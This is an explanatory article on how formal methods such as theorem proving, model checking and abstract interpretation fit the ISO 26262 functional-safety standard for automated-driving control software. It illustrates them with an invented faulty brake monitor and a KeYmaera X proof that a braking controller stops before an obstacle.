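# Formal methods for the functional safety of autonomous vehicle control software under ISO 26262

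## What are ISO 26262 and formal methods?

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. It was first published in 2011 as the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, and a second edition followed in 2018. Formal methods are techniques for describing a system mathematically and using a computer to help prove that the description has a required property. Both are relevant to automated driving systems (ADS), which perform the whole driving task without human supervision. An error in the software that brakes or steers such a car can kill people, and testing cannot cover every situation the car will meet.

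*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) traces the legal weight of the standard, which is not itself a law, to product liability. A manufacturer in the European Union is liable for harm from a defective product even without being at fault, but some countries, including Germany, make an exception if the defect could not have been detected or avoided with the technology available at the time. Experts treat ISO 26262 as a more or less complete record of what that technology allows.

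ISO 26262 defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Only injury to people counts as harm, so damage to the car alone does not. Some risk always remains, and it is unreasonable when society's moral standards would reject it. A malfunction is a departure from what the designers intended, so the standard does not cover a car that behaves dangerously but exactly as intended. In its summary of Part 6, the part on software, ISO (2018) excludes the "nominal performance" of a system from the scope. A companion standard, ISO 21448 on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards from intended behavior.

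### How the standard rates a hazard

Work under the standard starts with a description of the function and its limits. Engineers then carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). They list the function's possible malfunctions, consider each one in a range of driving situations, and rate each resulting hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and expresses how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction would matter. Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how rigorous development must be, from A (least rigorous) to D (most rigorous). A rating of QM, for "quality management", means that ordinary engineering practice is enough.

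| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Schildbach points out that the table reduces to a sum of the three digits. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, and 7 gives A. Any lower total gives QM, as does a zero on any scale.

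Suppose a car fails to slow down when its automated system requests braking. Driving in traffic is an everyday situation (E4), and a collision at speed can kill (S3). If an attentive driver has a working brake pedal, an analyst might judge the event normally controllable (C2), and the three ratings add up to 9, which gives ASIL C. With nobody at the pedal, the controllability rating becomes C3 and the result becomes ASIL D.

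In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for the US road safety agency NHTSA, Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) found the same effect. They rated the sudden loss of automated lane centering at ASIL B when an engaged driver supervises, and at ASIL D when the driver has stopped paying attention or the car drives itself. However, an engaged driver does not always lower the rating. The study assigned ASIL D to steering that actively pushes the car out of its lane at every level of automation, and to complete loss of braking in a conventional car with an engaged driver.

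Rating a driverless car C3 is more a cautious convention than a rule. Brewer and colleagues found no clear guidance in the standard for cars that need no driver, some of which have no pedals or steering wheel, so they chose the most conservative value. They quote a definition of controllability that covers the timely reactions of all "persons involved", which could in principle give some credit for a pedestrian who jumps aside. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, quote a version that names only the driver, and conclude that the scale cannot be applied directly to such cars. They propose instead to measure the probability that, after a given fault in given conditions, the car's own fallback brings it to a safe stop in time without creating a new hazard. This proposal is not part of ISO 26262, and it could be circular, because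 if a good fallback lowered the hazard's ASIL, the standard would require less rigour from the software that provides the fallback.

*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) notes that parts carried over from conventional vehicles inherit higher ASILs than their designers planned for, so engineers have to analyse them again.

### From safety goal to software unit

Each hazardous event leads to a safety goal, a top-level requirement on the vehicle, which engineers refine step by step until it applies to a piece of code. In a driverless car, the brake command is a packet sent over the car's data network to an actuator, rather than a foot on a pedal, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. The table shows this refinement for the loss of such packets. Brewer and colleagues wrote the safety goal for a hydraulic brake system, but the design and its numbers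 are invented for illustration.

| Step | Part of the standard | Loss of braking |
|---|---|---|
| HARA | 3 | The car does not slow down when the ADS requests it: S3, E4, C3, so ASIL D |
| Safety goal | 3 | Prevent insufficient braking and loss of braking under all operating conditions |
| Functional safety requirement | 3 | Detect loss of the main braking path and stop the car by an independent path in time |
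| Technical safety requirement | 4 | The ADS computer sends a brake message every 10 milliseconds; the brake controller uses the backup path whenever the last three messages are missing |
| Software safety requirement | 6 | A monitor counts consecutive missing messages and requests the backup for as long as at least the last three are missing |
| Software unit | 6 | A short function in the language C that runs every 10 milliseconds and updates the count |
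| Verification | 6 | Reviews, analyses and tests of the unit, then of the integrated software |

"In time" means within the fault tolerant time interval, which is how long a fault can be present before a hazardous event occurs. Each requirement inherits the ASIL of its parent, and a requirement with several parents takes the highest of their ASILs. Engineers may lower the ASIL by decomposition if two redundant and sufficiently independent elements can each satisfy the parent requirement. Two ASIL B elements can then replace one ASIL D element. Verification proceeds back up through the same levels of requirements, which is why engineers draw the whole process as a V.

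Battikha and Smith summarize the logic of the chain in *How to Stay Out of the News with ISO26262-Compliant Verification*, a tutorial from the chip-design company Mentor. The car meets a safety goal if the list of requirements under it is complete and each requirement is true. A mathematical proof can show whether the code satisfies a given requirement, but whether the list is complete depends largely on the engineers who wrote it.

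### Random and systematic faults

Hardware faults occur at random, so engineers can treat them statistically. Battikha and Smith list vibration, moisture, electromagnetic interference and the slow migration of metal inside a chip among the causes. Engineers measure the fault rate in "fit", where 1 fit is one fault in a billion hours. Schildbach gives the target as 10 fit for ASIL D and 100 fit for ASIL B and C. Redundancy helps because two independent components seldom fail at the same moment.

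Systematic faults enter during development, through a wrong requirement, a vague specification or a coding mistake. Hardware designs can contain them too, but all software faults are systematic because programs do not wear out.

Suppose the brake monitor stores its count of missing messages in a single byte, which holds values from 0 to 255, and requests the backup whenever the count is 3 or more. If the messages stop for good, the backup correctly engages after 30 milliseconds. But at the 256th missing message, 2.56 seconds into the outage, the count wraps round to zero and the monitor withdraws its request for three cycles. A car braking from motorway speed may still be moving at that point. A test that cuts the messages for one second will not reveal the fault, however often it is repeated.

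Every car with this code has the fault, and a second computer running the same code would drop the request in the same cycle. Having another team write a second version may not help either, as Schildbach cites studies in which independent teams were likely to make the same errors. The standard therefore concentrates on how people develop software, and its tables recommend methods, including formal verification, according to the ASIL.

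### Which software counts as control software

An automated driving system (ADS) runs in a loop with three stages: sense, plan and act. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a typical design in which cameras, radar, laser scanners, satellite positioning and maps feed software that locates the car, identifies objects around it and predicts how they will move. A planner then proposes a manoeuvre and a path. Controllers convert the path into commands to the steering, brakes and motor, the car moves, and the sensors observe the result. A second channel runs alongside this main channel, which is called the "doer". A checker examines the doer's proposals, and a selector can approve them, reject them or hand over to a fallback that brings the car to a minimal-risk condition.

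Schildbach notes that ISO 26262 uses "controller" for almost any embedded program that turns inputs and objectives into commands, while his own paper uses the narrower sense from control theory. "Control software" here covers the act stage and the rule-based part of planning: the logic that changes modes or decides on a lane change, the safety checker, and the feedback controllers that follow the chosen path. It includes the brake monitor but not perception. A planner that has learned its behaviour from data is also excluded, but the control software checks its proposals.

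### What driving tests can show

A feedback controller is hard to test because its outputs affect its later inputs. A slightly late brake command changes the car's speed, which changes the next sensor readings, and the difference carries into every later cycle. Each test case is therefore a whole sequence of inputs. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) gives the example of a simulated urban road, where only ten strengths of fog or darkness at each of 133 positions produce 10<sup>133</sup> combinations.

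The alternative is to give up on coverage and estimate the crash rate from miles driven. The best-known calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 study for the RAND Corporation. If the probability of a death in any one mile is *p*, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no higher than *p*, a tester must drive enough miles without a death to bring that probability down to 5 per cent, which is roughly 3/*p* miles. For a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about that of American drivers at the time, this is 275 million miles, as the news article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

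Even this figure understates the driving needed, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test and that the car need only be shown to be no worse than the benchmark. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) collects estimates of 5 to 30 billion miles for showing various degrees of improvement, though it criticises them for using bell-curve statistics, which are inaccurate when crashes are few. Schildbach observes that, strictly speaking, nobody may change the system during the test. Kalra and Paddock concluded that existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive enough miles. Fleets have grown since 2016, which weakens that part of the argument. But when a fleet collects its miles on public roads with passengers aboard, the evidence arrives after release, and each software update raises the question of which earlier miles still count.

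### What a formal proof consists of

Testing runs a system on chosen inputs. According to Ghalan and colleagues, formal verification starts from a mathematically described set of inputs and computes a guarantee for every input in the set, including those never tested.

Formal verification needs a specification, which uses a language with exact meaning to state what must hold. For the brake monitor, the specification is that the backup request is on in every cycle in which at least the last three messages are missing. Formal verification also needs a model, which consists of the system's possible states, the states it may start in, and a rule for which states can follow which. A proof is a finite chain of steps from the model to the specification. Each step must follow a fixed rule of logic, so a machine can check the proof. A method is sound if it never reports that a property holds when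 the model can violate it. A sound method can still raise false alarms, and soundness does not guarantee that the model matches the car.

Many proofs about control software rely on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and after every step. If the programmer repairs the monitor so that the count stops at 3, the invariant is that the stored count equals the number of consecutive missing messages, or 3 if there are more. Both numbers start at zero and return to zero when a message arrives. When a message is missing, both rise by one, except that the stored count stays at 3 once it gets there. These checks cover outages of any length. In the faulty version, the corresponding invariant is that the two numbers are always equal, and it fails at the next missing message after the count reaches 255.

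### The families of methods

Theorem proving covers the widest range of systems and properties. The user writes the model and the specification as formulas, and the prover checks a proof, filling in some steps itself. The formulas can describe real numbers, continuous motion and systems of unlimited size, so one theorem could cover the monitor for every possible threshold, or relate its delay to the distance the car needs to stop. A successful attempt produces a proof that the machine has checked line by line, but a failed attempt may show only that the user has not found the right argument. Ghalan and colleagues mention two well-known products of this approach, the CompCert compiler for C and the seL4 operating-system kernel, and consider such provers relevant to certifying deterministic components under ISO 26262. Theorem proving has traditionally required more expert labour than the other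 methods, although AI models now write a growing share of the proofs.

Model checking replaces the human argument with a search. The user builds a model with finitely many states and writes a property, usually about the order of events, and the program automatically explores every state the model can reach. It either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a step-by-step run that ends in a violation. A model of the faulty monitor needs at most 1,024 states, because the stored count has 256 possible values and the true number of missing messages falls into four cases (0, 1, 2, or 3 and above). The search would return a run of 256 missing messages. Large models are hard to check because each additional on-off variable doubles the number of possible states, and thirty such variables allow more than a billion. Speeds and distances vary continuously, so they must be simplified first.

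Abstract interpretation analyses the program itself, and the user need not write a specification for common errors such as division by zero, access outside an array or arithmetic overflow. The analyser computes ranges that are certain to contain the program's exact values. For the faulty monitor, it finds that the count lies between 0 and 255. Adding one may therefore give 256, which does not fit in a byte, so an analyser that checks for wrap-around raises an alarm. In the repaired version, the range is 0 to 3 and the alarm disappears. Because the ranges are deliberately too wide, some alarms concern errors that can never occur. Starting the analysis takes little work, and most of the effort goes into sorting the alarms and tuning the analyser to produce fewer.

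Deductive verification also works on source code, but it can prove that the code does what it is meant to do as well as that it won't crash. The programmer attaches a contract to each function. For the monitor, the contract would assume that the count is between 0 and 3 on entry, and guarantee that on exit the count is zero if a message arrived, and otherwise one higher, up to a limit of 3. A tool translates the code and contract into logical formulas that are true only if the code keeps the contract, and passes them to an automatic solver. The solver either proves the formulas for all permitted inputs or fails to prove one, which may point to a bug, a weak contract or a limit of the solver. Most of the work is writing the contracts and finding an invariant for every loop, which can take considerable effort for intricate code.

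In synthesis, a tool constructs the controller, so engineers don't have to write the control logic. They write a specification and a model of what the surroundings may do, and the tool produces a controller that satisfies the specification under every behaviour the model allows. Human effort therefore moves into the specification, where an omission is dangerous because the controller may do anything the specification doesn't rule out. The computation grows quickly with the size of the problem, so synthesis is better suited to small pieces of decision logic. Sometimes no controller can satisfy the specification. If the engineer added a requirement that the monitor never request the backup while the main braking path still works, the tool would report a conflict, because three messages can go missing on a working path and the monitor sees only the messages.

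## What does ISO 26262 ask for regarding formal methods?

ISO 26262 recommends formal methods for some tasks but does not require them. The current edition, from 2018, lists them in its tables on safety requirements, software architecture and software units. They never receive the highest level of recommendation in the software tables, so a team can develop compliant brake software at ASIL D without formally proving any of its properties.

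### Where formal methods appear

The standard distinguishes using a formal notation from formal verification. A notation is formal if its grammar and meaning are both completely defined, and semi-formal if its grammar is completely defined but the definition of its meaning may be incomplete.

The brake monitor can illustrate the difference. An engineer might first write: "Request the backup when three messages are missing." Colleagues could disagree about whether the three must be consecutive, or whether the request should end when a fourth goes missing. A semi-formal version fits the sentence to a fixed template: "While at least the last three messages are missing, the monitor shall request the backup path." For a formal version, let *m*(*t*) mean that the message due in cycle *t* is missing, and *b*(*t*) that the monitor requests the backup in that cycle. The requirement is then, for every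 cycle *t*,

*m*(*t*) ∧ *m*(*t* − 1) ∧ *m*(*t* − 2) → *b*(*t*)

where ∧ means "and" and → means "implies". The formula brings out a choice that both sentences hide, because it still lets the monitor request the backup at other times. An engineer who wants to forbid that has to replace → with ↔, "if and only if".

Clause 6 of Part 8 covers how engineers write and manage safety requirements, and lists informal, semi-formal and formal notations. NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262*, which maps the chip company's software process to the standard line by line, requires at least semi-formal notation at ASIL C and D and allows formal notation at any ASIL. The clause also lists formal verification as one way to check the requirements themselves, for example to show that no two conflict.

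The other entries are in Part 6, on software. Ansys' *Efficient Development of Safe Automotive Software with ISO 26262 and ASPICE* (2022), a handbook from a company that sells modelling and verification tools, reproduces the tables. These are the marks for formal methods and their closest relatives, where ++ is the highest mark and o the lowest:

| Task | Clause of Part 6 | Entry | A | B | C | D |
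|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the architecture | 7 | Semi-formal notations | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Describe the architecture | 7 | Formal notations | + | + | + | + |
| Verify the architecture | 7 | Formal verification | o | o | + | + |
| Describe the unit design | 8 | Semi-formal notations | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Describe the unit design | 8 | Formal notations | + | + | + | + |
| Verify the unit | 9 | Semi-formal verification | + | + | ++ | ++ |
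| Verify the unit | 9 | Formal verification | o | o | + | + |
| Verify the unit | 9 | Static analyses based on abstract interpretation | + | + | + | + |

At ASIL D, ISO 26262 recommends most other methods of verifying units and architecture more strongly than formal verification. Ten of the fourteen methods for unit verification have the highest mark at that level, including inspection, static code analysis and tests based on requirements. Formal verification has the same middle mark as pair programming, in which two developers write code together. At ASIL A and B, the standard recommends pair programming but not formal verification. Six of the eight methods for verifying the architecture have the highest mark at ASIL D, including simulation and building a prototype, and formal verification is the only one with the middle mark. Among notations, natural language has the highest mark at every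 ASIL, although a footnote presents it as a complement to the other notations.

### How to read the tables

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) marks a method "++" if it highly recommends the method for the given ASIL, "+" if it recommends it, and "o" if it makes no recommendation for or against it. A team can therefore still choose to prove an ASIL A unit correct when the method is marked "o".

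Which methods a team has to apply depends on both the label in the left-hand column of a table and the mark. Entries with a plain number (1, 2, 3) are consecutive, and the team has to apply every one marked + or ++ at its ASIL. Entries with a number and a letter (1a, 1b, 1c) are alternatives. The team chooses an appropriate combination of these and should prefer methods with higher marks. ISO (2018) repeats these rules in Part 8.

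All the entries in the table above are alternatives, including formal verification of a unit (entry 1e). If formal verification were a consecutive entry with the same marks, every ASIL C and D team would have to carry it out or justify omitting it.

Ansys summarizes the rules as AND for consecutive entries and OR for alternatives. This shorthand is useful, but OR could suggest that any one method is enough. ISO 26262 allows a team to rely on a single method only if it can justify the choice.

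The justification, which the standard calls a rationale, also depends on the kind of entry. For alternative entries, a team must argue that the methods it selected satisfy the requirement the table belongs to. An argument based on the listed methods is sufficient, and the team need not explain why it left out the others. For consecutive entries, a team that replaces a listed method with an unlisted one must explain why the replacement satisfies the requirement. If the team can show that some of the entries are enough on their own, it need not explain why it omitted the rest.

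An ASIL D team that applies the highly recommended methods can therefore skip formal verification without mentioning it. This freedom also helps a team that wants to use proof, because ISO allows combinations that include methods not listed in the table and states that the table implies no bias against those methods. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) reports that Leitner-Fischer and Leue examined the standard's recommendations and concluded that formal methods support its safety life cycle, but did not apply their analysis to an actual system.

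The requirements are stricter than the tables. A team must meet each requirement unless it shows that the requirement does not apply or gives a rationale for non-compliance that passes an evaluation under Part 2. For unit verification, the team needs evidence that the design meets the software requirements, that the code matches the design and the hardware interface, that the safety measures are in place, and that the unit has enough resources. It also needs confidence that the unit does nothing unintended. A proof of the brake monitor's contract would be strong evidence that the code does what the requirement specifies, but it would not show that the processor finishes within 10 milliseconds.

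### What a compliant team can miss

The faulty brake monitor's count of missing messages wraps round to zero at the 256th. Even if the team applies every relevant method that ISO 26262 highly recommends at ASIL D, whether it finds this fault depends on how it chooses its tests.

A separate table in the standard lists three measures of how much of the code the tests exercise. At ASIL D, the standard highly recommends the most demanding of these, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. But the monitor makes only two simple decisions, whether a message has arrived and whether the count is at least 3. A single test with three missing messages followed by one that arrives therefore achieves full MC/DC without revealing the fault.

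Another table, on deriving test cases, highly recommends boundary value analysis from ASIL B upwards, meaning tests close to, at and beyond the limits of a range. A tester who takes the boundary from the requirement will try two, three and four missing messages and miss the fault, while one who considers the limit of a byte will try 255 and 256 and find it. Fault injection, also highly recommended at ASIL D, would reveal the fault if someone corrupted the stored count to 255 during an outage. An inspector might notice it too.

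The compliant route gives the team several chances to find the fault, but each depends on someone thinking to test the 256th message. A sound analyser that checks for wrap-around raises an alarm even if nobody thought of that case, yet ISO 26262 only recommends it (+).

Decomposition can weaken the recommendation further, because ISO specifies that the resulting ASIL determines which requirements and recommendations apply. If engineers split an ASIL D braking requirement between two independent ASIL B channels, the mark for formal verification of each channel's software drops from + to o, and the mark for semi-formal verification drops from ++ to +. The lower marks depend on the channels being independent, which is harder to achieve in software than in hardware.

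### Formal, semi-formal and static analysis

In ISO 26262, formal verification means proving a system correct against a specification in formal notation. Semi-formal verification uses a semi-formal description instead. Ansys reproduces a footnote that lists pseudocode and models in UML, SysML, Simulink or Stateflow as examples of semi-formal notation. UML and SysML are general diagram languages for software and systems, while Simulink and Stateflow are commercial tools for drawing controllers as block diagrams and state machines. A typical semi-formal check generates input sequences from such a model and compares the code's outputs with the model's. This can be thorough, but it covers only the generated sequences. NVIDIA also counts contract checks that run during testing as semi-formal verification.

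The boundary between semi-formal and formal is less clear in practice than in the vocabulary. The footnote classes a Stateflow chart as semi-formal, but a tool can translate the chart into a mathematical model and search all of its states. This formally verifies the translation, but the result applies to the original chart only as far as the translation matches how the engineers and the code generator interpret it. Ansys presents its own modelling language, Scade, as formal, so engineers don't have to translate anything by hand before running its verifier. Ansys has a commercial reason to stress this, but the technical point is sound, because a language with one exact meaning makes a mismatch between the model and the proof less likely.

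Unit verification has three rows that a newcomer could easily confuse:

- Static code analysis, with the highest mark at every ASIL, includes searching code for patterns that match known faults and checking it against coding guidelines such as MISRA C, a widely used set of rules for the language C.
- Static analyses based on abstract interpretation, recommended at every ASIL, track what the program's values and pointers could do.
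- Formal verification, recommended at ASIL C and D, proves that the unit meets its specification.

The standard uses "abstract interpretation" more loosely than computer scientists do. Its footnote calls the phrase a collective term for extended static analysis, which includes adding information about meaning to a compiler's internal representation of the code, then checking for uninitialised variables, misused pointers or deadlocks. This description doesn't require soundness, so a tool that finds many such errors but misses some could qualify for the row, as could an analyser that guarantees their absence.

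AbsInt, the company behind the sound analyser Astrée, argues that sound static analysis is a formal method. This is reasonable, since a run without alarms amounts to a proof that no error of the kind the tool checks for can occur. But the proof does not cover other errors, so an analyser can prove that the monitor never divides by zero even if the monitor requests the backup after four missing messages instead of the required three.

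Formal tools can also contribute to highly recommended rows. Control flow analysis examines the order in which a program can execute its steps, and data flow analysis examines where values come from and where they go. Both have the highest mark at ASIL C and D. Another footnote allows either to form part of formal verification, static code analysis or abstract interpretation. A team that runs a sound analyser may therefore obtain evidence for several rows from one tool, which is a stronger practical reason to buy it than the single + in its own row.

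### Feedback controllers

Part 6 covers formal methods for software architecture and software units, but none of its table rows mentions feedback systems. This matters for automated driving because many important properties depend on both the car and its software. For example, engineers can't prove that a car stays in its lane from a C function alone. They also need a model of how the car responds to steering and a bound on the error in the sensor readings.

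Under ISO 26262, engineers deal with the car's motion before unit verification, when they refine the safety goal into technical and software requirements. The resulting requirement for a unit may only limit how much the steering command can change in one cycle. A code verifier can prove that the unit respects this limit, but the formal verification rows in Part 6 do not address whether the limit keeps the car in its lane.

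ISO 26262 does not prevent a team from proving claims about the car and its controller together. The clause on safety requirements in Part 8 covers more than software, and the rules for alternative entries allow for unlisted methods. But the tables give little guidance on which assumptions about the road, tyres or sensors an assessor should accept in such a proof.

### Comparison with industrial and aviation standards

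ISO 26262 is adapted from IEC 61508, a general standard that uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019), a literature review, notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends formal methods at high SILs. For software verification, however, IEC 61508 highly recommends formal proof only at SIL 4 and recommends it at SIL 2 and 3. There is no official conversion between SILs and the automotive levels (ASIL), but engineers usually compare ASIL D with SIL 3. At those levels the two standards' recommendations are about equally strong, so the difference between the standards is smaller than the review's description suggests.

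In aviation, by contrast, developers must meet the objectives of DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. Its supplement DO-333, published in 2011, explains how formal methods can help meet them. Under DO-333, an analysis counts toward these objectives only if the notation has a precise meaning, the method is sound, and the developer states and justifies every assumption. A proof that meets these conditions can replace some reviews and tests.

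The supplement also deals with a difficulty that arises when proof replaces testing. Coverage measures such as MC/DC reveal code that no test has exercised, and therefore sometimes reveal missing requirements or functions that nobody asked for. If there are no tests, there is no coverage to measure. DO-333 requires the developer to close this gap in other ways:

- show that the proof covers each requirement completely
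- show that the set of requirements is complete
- look for unintended dependencies between inputs and outputs
- look for code that serves no requirement

Some testing on the real hardware is still necessary, because a proof about source code cannot show that the program works with the actual processor and its devices.

ISO 26262 has no equivalent supplement. A car company that wants to prove a unit correct and omit some of its tests has to build the argument itself and persuade an assessor. An experienced team may welcome this freedom. But a company deciding whether to invest in formal methods cannot be sure how many tests the proofs will replace, whereas an aircraft supplier can read the conditions in advance.

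### From the 2011 edition to the third

The first edition already included formal verification, and *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes the same three marks. According to AbsInt, whose account follows the 2011 edition's table numbers, formal verification of the architecture was recommended at ASIL C and D, as it is now. The foreword to the 2018 edition lists new guidance on model-based development and software safety analysis among the main changes, but does not mention formal methods there.

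The more important change is in how the methods are arranged. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reproduces the 2011 table for verifying the design and implementation of units. The table lists eight methods, all reviews or analyses, including formal verification and, last, "semantic code analysis". The summary of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2011) lists "software unit testing" as a separate topic. AbsInt criticised this division because it seemed to imply that engineers analyse source code and test binary code, although some analysers work directly on the binary.

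In 2018 the committee combined the two topics as "software unit verification". The new table lists proofs, reviews, analyses and tests as alternatives, and "static analyses based on abstract interpretation" replaces semantic code analysis. This improves the position of formal verification even without a change to its mark, because a team can now present a proof and tests as parts of one combination, with one rationale, and argue that the proof makes some tests unnecessary. NVIDIA does this in its process for requirements it has formally proved.

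ISO is preparing a third edition. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the testing and certification company UL forecast updated requirements for software development, adaptations of Part 6 to machine learning and closer alignment with newer standards such as ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. UL did not expect publication before 2027, and its preview does not mention formal methods.

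The parts are at different stages in the public records. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* is a draft international standard, on which national standards bodies vote and comment. The 12-week ballot opened on 14 October 2026, so it runs until early January 2027. Part 8 includes the clauses on safety requirements and on confidence in software tools, so the ballot matters to anyone who relies on a prover.

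Part 6, which contains the software tables, appeared to be further behind in June 2026, when the German standards body DIN still listed it as a working draft on its project page, *Road vehicles*. The page gives 21 October 2024 as the start of the revision, and the draft may have advanced since June. ISO reviewed and confirmed the 2018 edition of Part 6 in 2024 and now marks it "to be revised". Until a new edition replaces it, formal verification remains a recommended alternative at ASIL C and D.

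## How does a theorem prover show that a driving controller cannot hit an obstacle?

A proof that a car stops in time needs a model of both the car's software and its motion. Engineers call such a model a hybrid system because it combines discrete steps, in which the software chooses an acceleration, with the car's continuous motion. Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a language for describing hybrid systems and proving their properties, and KeYmaera X is a theorem prover built for it. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) lists highway lane control, surgical robots and a lift controller among the applications of KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X.

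### A braking car as a hybrid program

Suppose a car at position *x* drives at speed *v* towards an obstacle at position *m*. Its brakes can slow it at rate *b*, its motor can accelerate it at up to *A*, and its controller runs at least once every ε seconds. The car must never pass *m*.

In dL, the model is a hybrid program, which uses a few kinds of statement:

| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| *a* := −*b* | Set *a* to −*b* |
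| *a* := ∗ | Set *a* to any real number |
| ?*P* | Continue only if *P* is true; otherwise discard this run |
| α ∪ β | Run either α or β |
| α; β | Run α, then β |
| α∗ | Repeat α any number of times, including zero |
| *x*′ = *v* & *Q* | Let *x* change at rate *v* for any length of time while *Q* stays true |

The controller has three options:

*control* = (*a* := −*b*) ∪ (?*safe*; *a* := ∗; ?(−*b* ≤ *a* ≤ *A*)) ∪ (?(*v* = 0); *a* := 0)

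The controller can always brake. If a condition called *safe* holds, it can choose any acceleration between −*b* and *A*. If the car is standing still, it can stay there. The free choice of acceleration represents the planner, so the proof will cover every planner that keeps within these limits, however it works internally.

The car then moves:

*motion* = *t* := 0; {*x*′ = *v*, *v*′ = *a*, *t*′ = 1 & *v* ≥ 0 ∧ *t* ≤ ε}

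The clock *t* limits the time between decisions to ε seconds, and the condition *v* ≥ 0 prevents the car from reversing. Because the motion can end at any moment up to ε, the proof covers irregular timing and every instant between two decisions.

With *b* and ε positive and *A* at least zero, the safety property is

*v* ≥ 0 ∧ *v*²/(2*b*) ≤ *m* − *x* → [(*control*; *motion*)∗] *x* ≤ *m*

The square brackets mean "after every possible run of this program". If the car starts slowly enough or far enough away, it will not have passed *m* after any number of cycles, whatever the planner chooses in each one.

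### Finding the invariant and the test

The proof needs an invariant, but the safety property *x* ≤ *m* is too weak to be one. A car travelling at 20 m/s one metre before the obstacle satisfies the property, but no controller can stop the car in time.

A better candidate comes from asking where the car would stop if it braked now. Braking from speed *v* takes *v*/*b* seconds and covers *v*²/(2*b*) metres, so the stopping point is *x* + *v*²/(2*b*). The invariant is that this point does not lie beyond the obstacle:

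*v*²/(2*b*) ≤ *m* − *x*

At 20 m/s with *b* = 6 m/s², the car needs 33.3 metres to stop.

The condition *safe* has to look one cycle further ahead. In the worst case, the car accelerates at *A* for the full ε seconds before the controller runs again. It covers ε*v* + *A*ε²/2 metres, reaches speed *v* + *A*ε, and then needs (*v* + *A*ε)²/(2*b*) metres to brake. Adding the two distances and expanding the square gives

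*m* − *x* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*A*ε²/2 + ε*v*)

With *A* = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, the car needs about 36.0 metres. It travels 2.0 of the additional 2.7 metres during the cycle and needs the other 0.7 metres to brake from its higher speed of 20.2 m/s. If fewer than 36.0 metres remain, the moving car has to brake.

A slower controller needs much more room. If ε is one second, the required distance rises to 61.3 metres, which affects how closely cars can follow each other. Loos, Witmer and colleagues (2013) studied the efficiency of such controllers in *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers*.

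### The proof in three steps

The program can repeat without limit, so nobody can check the cycles one by one. KeYmaera X's loop rule reduces the problem to three claims about the invariant.

1. **It holds at the start.** The safety property assumes it. A car parked anywhere before the obstacle also satisfies it, because its braking distance is zero.
2. **One cycle preserves it.** The stopping point moves at the rate *v* + *va*/*b*, which equals *v*(1 + *a*/*b*). While the car drives a distance *d* at constant acceleration, its stopping point therefore moves by (1 + *a*/*b*)*d*.
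   - If the car brakes, *a* is −*b* and the factor is zero, so the stopping point stays where it is.
   - If the planner chooses the acceleration, the factor is at most *A*/*b* + 1 and the distance at most *A*ε²/2 + ε*v*. Their product is the margin that *safe* demanded, so the stopping point cannot pass *m*.
   - If the car stands still, nothing changes.
3. **It implies safety.** A braking distance is never negative, so *m* − *x* is at least zero and the car has not passed *m*.

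The proof keeps the constants as symbols, so it covers both a lorry with weak brakes and a sports car with strong ones, as long as engineers put the right values into the test.

### What the prover automates

For this example, a person enters the model, the safety property and the invariant, and KeYmaera X can do most of the rest. It splits the program into its branches, solves the differential equations and reduces each branch to a formula about real numbers. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) describes how KeYmaera X then passes such formulas to the Wolfram Engine, a computer algebra system that decides whether they are true.

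Proofs about larger models need more human help. The arithmetic is decidable in principle, but the computing time can grow very quickly with the number of variables, so users split cases and simplify formulas by hand. When a differential equation has no solution that the prover can use, users have to reason from rates of change, as in the argument about the stopping point.

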